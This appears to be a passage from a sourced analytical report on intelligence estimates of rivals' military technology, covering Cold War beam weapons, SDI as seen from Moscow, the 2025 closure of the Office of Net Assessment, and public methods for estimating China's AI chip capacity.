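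Desch and other critics also accuse the office of inflating threats, especially the threat from China. Krepinevich, in his article for CNAS, instead credits the same work with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. China did become a much stronger military power, so the general warning was sound. But predicting that a large, fast-growing country will become a serious rival is different from estimating how strong it will be in a given year, and such an estimate could still have been far too high.

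The best test would be to compare the office's dated forecasts with what China built, as Garthoff did with the national estimates of Soviet forces. Outsiders cannot do this because the office kept most of its assessments secret. Many of the people who have seen them also have a stake in the result. Krepinevich worked in the office, and Watts served two tours there under Marshall, according to CSBA, another Washington research institute.

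### The order of March 2025 and what remains

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office's "disestablishment". His memo reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He also asked for a plan for a replacement within 30 days.

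The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, quotes him saying the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". Parnell did not explain how the new office would work differently. Lubin reports a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year, a small fraction of a defence budget of over $800 billion.

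The closure may also have had a political motive. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, points to a Pentagon social media post that accused the office of a part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a term President Trump's supporters use for the allegations that his 2016 campaign worked with Russia. An opinion article in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), called the closure a "vendetta-driven act of self-harm".

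Other critics were more concerned about what the Pentagon would lose. Yang argued that it would become worse at analysing Chinese strategy, raising the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. Krepinevich objected that the country was giving up independent and often contrarian advice just as it needed new ideas. He was defending an office where he had once worked, but his objection had merit. Officials busy with this year's crises and budgets have little time to ask how a rival's costs and weaknesses will develop over twenty years.

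Accounts differ on whether the office still exists. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, says that Hegseth later restored it with a smaller budget. The entry cites a Washington Post article of 24 October 2025, whose headline says that he "restores, downgrades" the office. The Department of Defense's directory for June 2026 records the abolition of the office and the post of director, and mentions no restoration. The August edition still lists net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions".

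These accounts may be compatible. The directory covers senior posts and is not presented as complete, so it might omit a revived office whose head was no longer a principal adviser to the secretary. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a summary of Pentagon budget papers, lists a request of $3.5 million for one of the office's research programmes in the 2026 financial year. A request does not prove that anyone spent the money, and this programme may have been only part of the office's budget, so the figure does not show the size of any cut. Official records confirm the closure but not the restoration. If the office has returned, its director has apparently lost the formal rank that Marshall and Baker held.

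## Soviet beam weapons as American intelligence saw them

In the mid-1970s, American intelligence analysts began arguing about a Soviet weapon that might not be possible to build. A directed-energy weapon would destroy its target with a laser, a particle beam or microwaves. Analysts comparing two armies can usually assume that both sides' tanks work, but before they could estimate how many beam weapons the Soviet Union had, they had to determine whether anyone could build one, a question that could not be settled with satellite photographs.

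### What a particle beam would have to do

A particle-beam weapon would use an accelerator, the kind of machine physicists use to study atomic nuclei, to fire electrons, protons or whole atoms at close to the speed of light. Its supporters hoped to destroy nuclear warheads in flight, since no warhead could dodge such a beam. The physicist Richard Garwin explained the difficulties to a group of senators in 1977. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charged Particle Beam* (1977), he said the system would have to track each warhead, tell it apart from decoys, hit it, measure any miss, correct the aim and confirm the kill.

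Aiming a beam was especially hard. A defensive missile with a nuclear warhead could destroy anything within some kilometres, but a beam a few centimetres wide had to strike the target itself. Garwin said that at ranges of 100 to 1,000 km, this required aim at least a thousand times more accurate. The earth's magnetic field would also bend the path of charged particles, so operators would have to aim to one side of the target. An attacker could disturb the field with nuclear explosions.

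The beam also had to reach its target intact. Panofsky (2007), in *Footnotes on particle-beam weapon history*, recalls calculating in the 1950s that collisions with air would scatter a proton beam too much unless the protons had very high energies. According to Physics Today's *Directed energy weapons* (1983), a charged beam spreads in space because its particles repel one another. Air cancels much of this repulsion, but beams in air are unstable, and many physicists doubted that they would ever be useful beyond a few kilometres. A beam of neutral atoms would avoid the spreading and bending in space, but if it missed, its operators could not tell by how much. The United States began its own particle-beam programme, Project Seesaw, in 1958 and cancelled it after a decade.

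These were strong reasons for doubt, but the physicists had shown only that the designs they knew about would fail. They could not rule out a Soviet discovery they had not heard of.

### General Keegan and the site near Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed that the Soviet Union had made the discoveries needed for a beam weapon. Much of his evidence came from satellite pictures of a secret site about 55 km south of Semipalatinsk. He tried to persuade the CIA, then retired in January 1977 and took his case to the press. On 2 May a trade magazine published Robinson (1977), *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, a long account of Keegan's evidence. Some officials told Robinson that the Soviet Union could have a prototype by 1978 and a working weapon by 1980. An editorial in Aviation Week (1977) warned that the weapon might soon neutralise the entire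 American missile force.

Fifteen years later, Americans visited the site and learned that Soviet engineers had used it to test nuclear rockets, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. The table, based on *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992), compares what Keegan's side inferred with what the visitors learned.

| What satellites saw | What Keegan and his supporters inferred | What it was |
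|---|---|---|
| Building about 60 m by 210 m, with concrete walls thought to be 3 m thick | Housing for an accelerator and its power supply | Building for servicing three test reactors at once |
| Steel segments of spheres about 18 m across, and a chamber dug in granite | Vessels to capture energy from nuclear explosions and power the beam | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Coolant for the tubes that would carry the beam | Propellant for the rocket reactors |
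| Five rings of sensors around the building | Instruments to track the beam or measure its impact | Monitors for radiation from open-air tests |
| Large hydrogen flames | Gas released by beam tests | Exhaust from reactor tests |

Keegan's team had done a great deal of work, but much of it showed only that Soviet engineers might be able to take steps towards a beam weapon, not that they had taken them. When physicists objected that nobody could weld steel thick enough to contain a nuclear explosion, the team found that Soviet engineers had a suitable process. When the physicists objected that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous to use as a coolant, the team found Soviet papers on the subject. The welding problem turned out not to exist, because the tanks had fairly thin walls supported from outside by concrete and rock.

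The team also argued by elimination. Physicists and the CIA's advisers suggested about 20 other uses for the site, including tests of ramjet engines or commercial reactors, and the Air Force rejected them all. Elimination works only if the list includes the correct explanation, and Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. Suppose an analyst gives a beam weapon a 5% chance, the 20 alternatives a combined 60%, and an explanation nobody has thought of 35%. Ruling out all 20 alternatives should raise her estimate for a beam weapon to 12.5%, but she will raise it to 100% if she forgets the 35%.

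Keegan and his advisers expected the site to release hydrogen gas, and early-warning satellites later detected it. But anyone who suspected a rocket test site would have expected the same thing, so detecting the gas did not help determine which explanation was right.

The mistake was easier to make because the Soviet Union scheduled reactor tests for times when American imaging satellites could not observe them. It had also never announced a nuclear rocket programme, and the United States had abandoned its own. The suspicion of beam weapons had some basis, since Soviet scientists used one of the reactors to test ideas for reactor-powered lasers. American intelligence reportedly observed more than half a dozen tests around 1976, but these do not seem to match the test dates Soviet sources gave.

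### Rejection of the claim and its effect on American programmes

Senior officials rejected Keegan's claim almost at once. President Carter saw no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough that would endanger the United States, and Harold Brown, his defence secretary, called the claim "without foundation". The Pentagon described the possibility as "remote" in The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977). The CIA did not believe the claim either. Nobody had established what the site was for, and the agency called it Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3.

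Daniel Graham's criticism was particularly telling because he had belonged to Team B, which had also worried about Soviet particle beams. He said that one worst-case analysis might be right, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is". "Never" is slightly too strong, but seven independent steps that each have an even chance will all succeed less than 1% of the time.

Aviation Week's editorial had already blamed such doubts on complacency and the arrogance of elderly scientists. It recalled that Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, had dismissed the idea of intercontinental missiles. Bush's mistake shows that eminent scientists can be wrong about a new weapon, but it was not evidence that this one would work, because scientists have also been right to doubt weapons that never worked.

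The alarm still helped to expand American programmes. According to Pike, it provided the political impetus for a large increase in directed-energy work under President Carter. The Pentagon began building a powerful chemical laser in 1978, awarded contracts for an aiming system in 1979 and started work on a large mirror in 1980. These projects later became part of Reagan's missile-defence programme.

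Keegan was probably only one cause of this growth. The armed services were studying high-energy lasers before his claims became famous, and most of the money went to lasers rather than the particle beams he had warned about. According to Physics Today, the Pentagon had $375 million for high-energy lasers and $47 million for particle beams in fiscal year 1983. Some officials still took the particle-beam threat seriously enough to plan against it. *Vulnerability Assessment of Charged Particle Beam Weapons*, a study from September 1979, looked for weaknesses in "prospective" Soviet weapons.

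### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Within about two years, Keegan's supporters were discussing a new site, Sary Shagan, the main Soviet test centre for missile defence, which was also in Kazakhstan. *Laser weapons and particle beams*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes a defence official saying that new intelligence from there "pretty well vindicates George". But Keegan's best-known claim was about a different kind of beam at a different site. If evidence of any beam research could vindicate him, it is hard to imagine what evidence could prove him wrong.

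Lasers were a more plausible weapon. In 1978 the US Navy had used one to destroy small anti-tank missiles in flight. It was much less clear whether a laser on the ground could damage a satellite hundreds of kilometres away or stop a nuclear warhead.

The Pentagon made its case to the public in *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet on Soviet forces. The 1984 and 1985 editions included an artist's picture of a bright beam shining straight up from a building at Sary Shagan. The caption claimed that lasers there could be used against satellites "today" and possibly against missiles in the future. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seeking 'Star Wars' Monopoly, Weinberger Says* (1985), the booklet forecast that large-scale deployment was unlikely before 2000, but that Soviet leaders might have a first anti-missile laser on the ground between about 1990 and 1995 if they skipped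 some tests and accepted a significant risk of failure. The Reagan administration was then asking for $3.7 billion for its own missile-defence research.

Analysts could not measure how well the weapons would work, so they measured the effort behind them. According to the Pentagon's booklet, more than 10,000 Soviet scientists and engineers were "associated with laser development". *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons*, an American paper from March 1985, connected about the same number with "lasers for weapons", a much narrower category, since most uses of lasers are not military.

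The paper also rejected attempts to calculate how much larger the Soviet effort was than the American one, and warned against exaggeration. But its summary credited the Soviet Union with a laser "capable of damaging" some American satellites, while the main text mentioned only one that could "interfere with" them. The difference matters because a laser might dazzle a satellite's camera without damaging anything.

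On 8 July 1989, ten Americans entered the building in the Pentagon's picture on a visit organised by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured arms control. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the ten, described the visit in a report printed with an article by the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989). The visitors had expected something like the two-megawatt laser that the United States had built in New Mexico. They found 19 small ruby lasers with a total average power of about 100 watts, and a carbon dioxide laser with a stated power of 20 kilowatts. Only 5–10% of the carbon dioxide laser's output reached the device that aimed the beam.

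Von Hippel concluded that even the full 20 kilowatts would be much weaker than sunlight by the time it reached a satellite. A simple calculation supports him. A perfect beam that started 30 cm wide would spread so much over 300 km that even its centre would be only about a tenth as intense as sunlight. Losses inside the building would reduce that to 1% of sunlight's intensity or less.

A hidden laser could have reached the aiming device only via one mirror, which was uncooled and exposed to outside dust. A powerful beam would have heated the dust and burned the mirror's coating. About a kilometre away, the visitors saw an empty underground hall some 70 metres long. Their hosts said they had once planned to put a high-powered laser there.

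After watching the visitors' videotape, the Pentagon announced "no change in our estimate". Its spokesman said the tape confirmed that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). At the time, the Pentagon was requesting $94.5 million for similar American weapons and citing the Soviet ones as a reason.

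Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, argued more persuasively that the visitors had seen only a "snapshot" of part of a much larger programme. Von Hippel acknowledged that they had spent about three hours there without a laser specialist, and that CIA analysts later told them about a possible second laser facility at Sary Shagan. These are good reasons to be cautious about the Soviet programme as a whole, but they do not support the Pentagon's claim about the lasers in this building.

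In the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex* (1989), von Hippel also went beyond his evidence in saying that the Pentagon's missile-defence programme had probably received an extra $10 billion because of the site. The Pentagon used Sary Shagan to justify the programme, but Reagan had announced it in 1983, a year before the picture appeared, and nobody can tell how much less Congress would have spent without the site.

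### Benford's objection and the Polyus launch

The physicist James Benford thought that von Hippel's account made the Soviet effort look too harmless. In *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* (2014), a letter to a physics magazine, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had a large missile-defence programme and had launched a laser battle station called Polyus in 1987. He also suspected that Soviet officials had removed equipment from Sary Shagan before the Americans arrived.

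Benford was right that the programme was real, but he got several details about Polyus wrong. The table compares his claims with Day and Kennedy (2023), *Barbarian in space*, and Gruntman (2015), *Laser space battle station Polyus*.

| Benford's claim about Polyus | What the other accounts show |
|---|---|
| It had a mass of 80 tons and went up on 15 May 1987 | Correct, but it failed to reach orbit |
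| It was a one-megawatt carbon dioxide laser | It was a spacecraft with a low-power laser for aiming, and its designers planned to fly the main laser later |
| Mikhail Gorbachev watched the launch | He visited the launch site that month but declined to attend |
| It was far ahead of anything the United States could do or was planning | The United States was studying a two-megawatt laser for use in orbit, though Soviet hardware was closer to launch |

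Polyus was a test version of Skif, a station that would have used a laser to destroy American satellites. Soviet designers had begun studying Skif in 1976, and more than 70 firms eventually worked on it. Before the launch, Soviet leaders restricted the experiments Polyus could carry out in orbit, and by one account banned them. After Polyus separated from its rocket, a software error left it pointing the wrong way, and its engines drove it back into the atmosphere. The government cancelled the remaining flights.

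In his 2014 reply in Physics Today, von Hippel accepted that the programme had been major but said it had largely ended by 1989. He also cited a history that described the laser aboard Polyus as a mock-up. This description is closer to the truth than Benford's, though Polyus also carried working equipment for a future weapon. Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* concludes that the main laser never came close enough to launch for anyone to judge whether it would have worked.

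Benford also had some reason to distrust what Soviet officials told visitors. In his 1989 article, Velikhov wrote that Soviet scientists had defeated proposals for beam weapons in the early 1970s and that the government had stopped work on them around 1972. He did not mention Polyus, which had flown two years earlier.

American analysts understood fairly well what Soviet designers were trying to do. The March 1985 paper *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons* forecast that the Soviet Union could have prototype space-based lasers for attacking satellites by the late 1980s, and the designers did plan to fly Skif's main laser in 1988. But at that stage the laser existed only as mock-ups or, at best, experimental models on the ground. The designers themselves did not know whether it would work, so even complete access to Soviet plans could not have settled the question for Washington.

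## The Strategic Defense Initiative as Moscow saw it

From 1983 Soviet analysts had to assess an American programme whose designers did not know whether it would work. On 23 March that year President Reagan proposed to develop defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. He called the decision "a new hope for our children in the 21st century" (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, formally began as a research programme in January 1984. By late 1993 it had cost more than $30 billion, according to the GAO. By then the Pentagon had dropped the name and had still not deployed a defence.

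### What the programme contained

The part of SDI closest to working was the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, which began in 1977, before SDI existed, and aimed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, says that the interceptor hit a mock warhead high above the Pacific on 10 June 1984, on its fourth flight. This was an achievement, but the test involved one target, and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads.

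Lasers and particle beams were much further from use. Spending on them peaked at $827 million in 1988 and fell to $162 million by 1993, according to GAO's 1993 report *Ballistic Missile Defense*.

The boldest claims concerned the X-ray laser, a device being developed at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into narrow beams. In December 1983 Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, told Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about a more powerful version, Super-Excalibur. He said a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

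Super-Excalibur was then mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Roy Woodruff, who managed the programme, drafted a correction that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director preferred that he not send it, so Woodruff briefed Nitze in person. The director later told Congress that there were no data to support the claim Woodruff had tried to correct, and told auditors that there were no data to refute it.

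GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reported that Woodruff and his colleagues had made many statements similar to Teller's. The agency refused a congressman's demand for a retraction, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. But the auditors had only compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones, without checking whether either set was correct, so they did not show that the shared optimism was justified. The laboratory also had an interest in optimism, since promising reports about the laser had helped to win federal money, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) noted.

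### Why Soviet leaders feared a defence that might not work

Soviet scientists quickly pointed out that SDI would be expensive, difficult and probably easy to evade. In *The strategic offense initiative?*, the historian Westwick (2008) asks why Soviet leaders did not simply let the Americans waste their money.

Even a poor defence could help a country that struck first. Suppose a country has 6,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 300. If the country fires them all, 5,700 get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys all but 400, only 100 get through. Soviet leaders could therefore see SDI as part of a plan for a first strike. Four days after Reagan's speech, General Secretary Yuri Andropov publicly accused the United States of preparing one. American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences, which they thought would be most useful against a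 weakened American retaliation.

Westwick also describes a Soviet fear, overlooked in most histories, that a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also attack targets on the ground with almost no warning. Soviet officials called SDI's devices "space-strike weapons" for this reason. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made the same argument in a letter to Reagan that June. The letter is weak evidence of what he believed, because he was writing to a rival during negotiations, but Soviet scientists had raised the same possibility in a draft report in 1983.

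Some Americans also took seriously the idea that missile-defence lasers could attack targets on the ground. Two analysts at a defence think tank calculated in 1985 that a laser system powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city within minutes. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, said in late 1986 that even the largest laser under consideration would need about a week to burn a city block. The estimates are hard to compare because the analysts considered a whole system and Poindexter was apparently describing one laser. Physicists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 thought that laser attacks on the ground were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons.

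American officials concluded that nobody would use SDI in this way, and Reagan assured Gorbachev that this was not its purpose. Gorbachev had already rejected such assurances in his letter: "Any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities". Americans had often applied the same worst-case logic to Soviet forces. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, even treated the Soviet fear as evidence of a Soviet weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Lead U.S. in ‘Star Wars’*, he insisted that Moscow opposed SDI because its own scientists had already found offensive uses for the technology.

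### What scientists, spies and designers told the leadership

Much of what historians know about the private Soviet debate comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, an official who worked on the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers suggest that Soviet leaders were at first less alarmed in private than in public. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw the arms industry held about 20 meetings, none of them about SDI. Hoffman writes in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* that the leaders were much more worried about the fast American missiles due to arrive in Western Europe that autumn.

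The most accurate forecast came from a panel of scientists under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which advised the commission that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet scientists knew the difficulties first-hand, because their own effort to destroy warheads with lasers had ended in failure in 1978. The forecast held up, and by the end of the 1980s American planners had turned from beams to small interceptor rockets. But a 1984 report by a group of scientists that included Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, warned that beams could blind command centres in a first strike. Another study under Sagdeev found that lasers in space would have limited use against targets on the ground, partly because clouds would block them.

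In early 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave high priority to American plans for weapons in space. Katayev recalled that his offices received about ten cables a day on military and technical subjects, of which 30–40% dealt with SDI and missile defence. Many only passed on press clippings, so a large number of reports might contain little independent evidence. Katayev thought that intelligence officers overestimated the threat because their greatest fear was underestimating it. Because none of them could prove that SDI would fail, they reported that it might succeed.

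Some Soviet experts could not understand why practical Americans would spend so much on such a doubtful system. They suspected that SDI was a hidden subsidy for arms firms. Hoffman calls this a projection of Soviet experience, in which the arms industry was central to government decisions.

That industry used SDI to promote its own projects. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons but did not commit to deploying anything. Two packages of countermeasures followed in 1987. The table follows Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which is based mainly on Katayev's papers.

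| Package | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D-20 (1985) | Missile defence from the ground | Moscow's new defence began experimental service in 1989; work on its successors had slowed |
| SK-1000 (1985) | Missile defence from space, and weapons against satellites | No sign of work on beam weapons after 1987; one interceptor flew in 1990 |
| Protivodeystviye, "counteraction" (1987) | Missiles that could get through a defence | Contingency plans that nobody carried out |
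| Kontseptsiya-R (1987) | Attacks on American defence satellites | One upgraded system in service from 1991 to 1993 |

The countermeasures included engines that burned out sooner, missiles that spun to spread a laser's heat, and better decoys. Most used proven technology. Soviet planners estimated that Kontseptsiya-R, the countermeasures program, would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 overstates the saving, because the industry had put almost every Soviet space project into that program, including the Mir space station. The comparison with D-20 is fairer and still shows a large saving.

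Gorbachev approved the research in 1985, but the following March he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He never built a Soviet version, and he turned down a proposal to overwhelm the American defence by raising the number of warheads on each of the largest Soviet missiles from 10 to 38.

### Whether cost and interest explain the Soviet reaction

Soviet intelligence officers had good reason to warn that SDI might work. An officer who wrongly dismissed the program would have left his country exposed, but such a warning could hardly be proved wrong.

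The case for worst-case planning fits the Soviet Union's situation less well. Underestimating SDI would have been disastrous only if Moscow had no time to recover, and a defence in space would take many years to build, where Soviet sensors could see most of the work. The countermeasures could wait for the next generation of Soviet missiles, due in the mid-1990s. Once planners had worked this out, they had much less to fear from underestimating SDI and much less reason to keep a large safety margin.

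The interest argument explains the 1985 packages better. Most of the projects in them already existed, and some were close to abandonment. One design bureau that had no long-range missile under development proposed one with a gliding warhead to get past American defences. Soviet bureaus had no shareholders or campaign donations, so an arms industry can exaggerate a threat without either, as long as the people who describe the threat will also receive the money to meet it.

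These designers had a further reason to believe in SDI. Beam weapons were unproven, so whether American ones could work was nearly the same question as whether Soviet ones could. If the designers had said that the American weapons could not work, they would have undermined their own requests to build similar ones. An air force, by contrast, can call an enemy bomber dangerous without claiming anything about its own.

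The arms industries also supplied each other with arguments. Reagan's order establishing SDI cited growing concern that Moscow might break out of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a fear that Hoffman considers exaggerated. In October 1985 Reagan said that the Soviet Union might have an advanced defence in space by the end of the century. Velikhov's panel had told the Soviet government that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely by then. The American case also relied on the Pentagon's figure of more than 10,000 Soviet laser specialists. According to experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times, analysts had calculated it by measuring laboratory roofs in satellite pictures and dividing the floor space by the room one scientist might need.

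Gorbachev opposed SDI even though he wanted to spend less on weapons, so a vested interest in arms spending does not explain his opposition. Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders doubted they could restrain their own weapons designers while the American programme continued. That would have given Gorbachev a reason to oppose SDI even if he expected it to fail.

The scientists' influence grew slowly. Their scepticism did not stop the 1985 packages, partly because their internal reports also recommended further research, which helped the industry make its case. The scientists began to win the argument once leaders had other ways to respond to SDI. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and arms talks offered a way to limit the threat. Officials could then accept the scientists' advice because they would have a response to SDI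 if the scientists were wrong.

Some accounts credit the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov with Gorbachev's decision to stop making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet obsession with it at a Moscow forum in February 1987, and Gorbachev dropped the condition within weeks. Westwick thinks this account is too simple, because Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989.

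### The plan to fake a hit

A state may also want its rival to overestimate it, because looking strong can deter an attack or win concessions. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon planned to make near misses look like hits in the first two flights of the Homing Overlay Experiment, to influence Soviet perceptions. The plan did not affect the result of either flight. The Pentagon dropped it before the third flight and never told Congress about it.

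In August 1993 four unnamed former officials said that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test of 1984, and that its deceptions had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The GAO then investigated and concluded that the collision was real and that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to see and had not told Congress, but the auditors thought the change itself reasonable.

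The plan therefore shows that American officials tried to inflate a Soviet estimate, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. They never faked a hit, and they had abandoned the plan more than a year before Moscow approved its packages of July 1985. The auditors examined only one experiment, however, so they could not rule out wider deception, which Soviet officials suspected. In its 1985 instructions, the KGB asked whether SDI was a "large-scale disinformation operation" meant to extract concessions.

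Such deception usually needs a good deal of truth. *Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981* describes a 1963 Czechoslovak operation to mislead NATO about the strength of the country's army, and explains that false information has to rest on facts the victim can check. A real interceptor flying near a real target would have met that requirement.

A government can also hardly deceive a rival about a test without deceiving its own legislature, which sees the same test and decides whether to fund more. By 1993 the law required the Pentagon to tell Congress when it planned to spread false information about such tests, according to the *Defense Department Report, Thursday, September 9* (1993). But claims meant to impress Congress can also mislead a rival unintentionally. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* found in 1992 that the programme's managers had inaccurately described some results of four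 of seven tests.

### The dispute over SDI and the end of the Cold War

Supporters of SDI argue that it forced Moscow to make concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believes SDI played some part in ending the Cold War and the Soviet Union.

The economic part of this argument is weak. The 1985 proposals would have cost tens of billions of roubles, but Podvig finds that most of the projects never got beyond paper research and that the most expensive ones had begun before SDI. He sees no measurable extra strain on the economy. He also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges the Soviet effort mainly by the hardware that factories built and tested. Hoffman agrees that SDI did not bankrupt the country, but he relies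 on the same official's papers as Podvig, so his agreement adds less support than it seems to.

The effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge. At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused. Supporters of SDI can reasonably call the offer a response to American pressure. Podvig argues that Moscow already wanted the cuts and saw SDI as an obstacle to them, and notes that Soviet negotiators had not changed their main positions when they agreed to resume talks in 1984. In 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, but only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI, which suggests that SDI had delayed agreement.

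SDI also failed to persuade Moscow that long-range missiles were a poor investment. Soviet designers flew the gliding warhead twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence system.

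## What outsiders can measure about a rival's AI

American analysts misread the site near Semipalatinsk, but they could photograph it. Outsiders can also photograph the buildings that house a rival's AI chips. The models are harder to observe because they are files, which a developer can copy or hide without changing anything a satellite could see. The parts of AI therefore differ greatly in opacity, the degree to which a capability leaves no trace that an outsider can observe and count. The table lists them roughly from most to least visible.

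| Part of AI capability | What outsiders can observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Scores on almost any test, if the developer lets people download the model | How much more its own engineers can get out of it |
| Chips and data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, dates of construction | Which chips are inside, and what they are doing |
| Training methods | Published papers, suspicious use of other firms' models | Anything the developer prefers not to publish |
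| Military use | Strategies, budgets, purchases | Whether the systems would work in a war |
| Unreleased models | Whatever the developer announces or lets slip | Nearly everything else |

### The chips at Horinger

Outsiders can use public evidence to estimate how much computing power a rival has. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the centre's computers draw 170 megawatts and provide as much processing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit.

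Epoch AI's estimate begins with dated satellite pictures of a site. Turning cooling fans leave coloured smears in the pictures, which shows that a building is operating. Parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers are weaker signs. Epoch AI works out the site's power from its cooling equipment, then uses company statements and the supply of Huawei chips to judge what is inside.

Satellites can't show whether the racks are full. Epoch AI assumes that each building is about 76% full, the reported figure for the surrounding district. The same reasoning would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents if the buildings were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

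Air Force analysts once used a similar method to estimate Soviet bomber production from a factory's floor space. Epoch AI has better evidence that the buildings it studies are in use, and others can check its forecasts. It expects another building to bring Huawei's Horinger data center to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, and one more to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. A companion article, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

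### National totals

Estimates of Huawei's total output vary more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg's reporting implied about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs alone. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. A 910C combines two processors, so counting processors instead of finished chips doubles the figure.

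The disagreement matters less when Huawei is compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, those gaps put Huawei's output at roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's.

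Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, obtained from smugglers or rented abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China's total compute could therefore depend heavily on US export decisions.

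Rented chips are the largest gap in these estimates. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but not of how much computing its firms rent from cloud providers. If the providers track this, they apparently don't tell the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government would need rules requiring providers to identify their customers. A satellite photo of a data centre in Malaysia would not show that a Chinese firm was training a model there.

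Even one company's chips can be hard to count. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models alarmed American investors in January 2025, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using about $5.6 million of computing time. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American firm Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only about 10,000 were H100s and most of the others were versions Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

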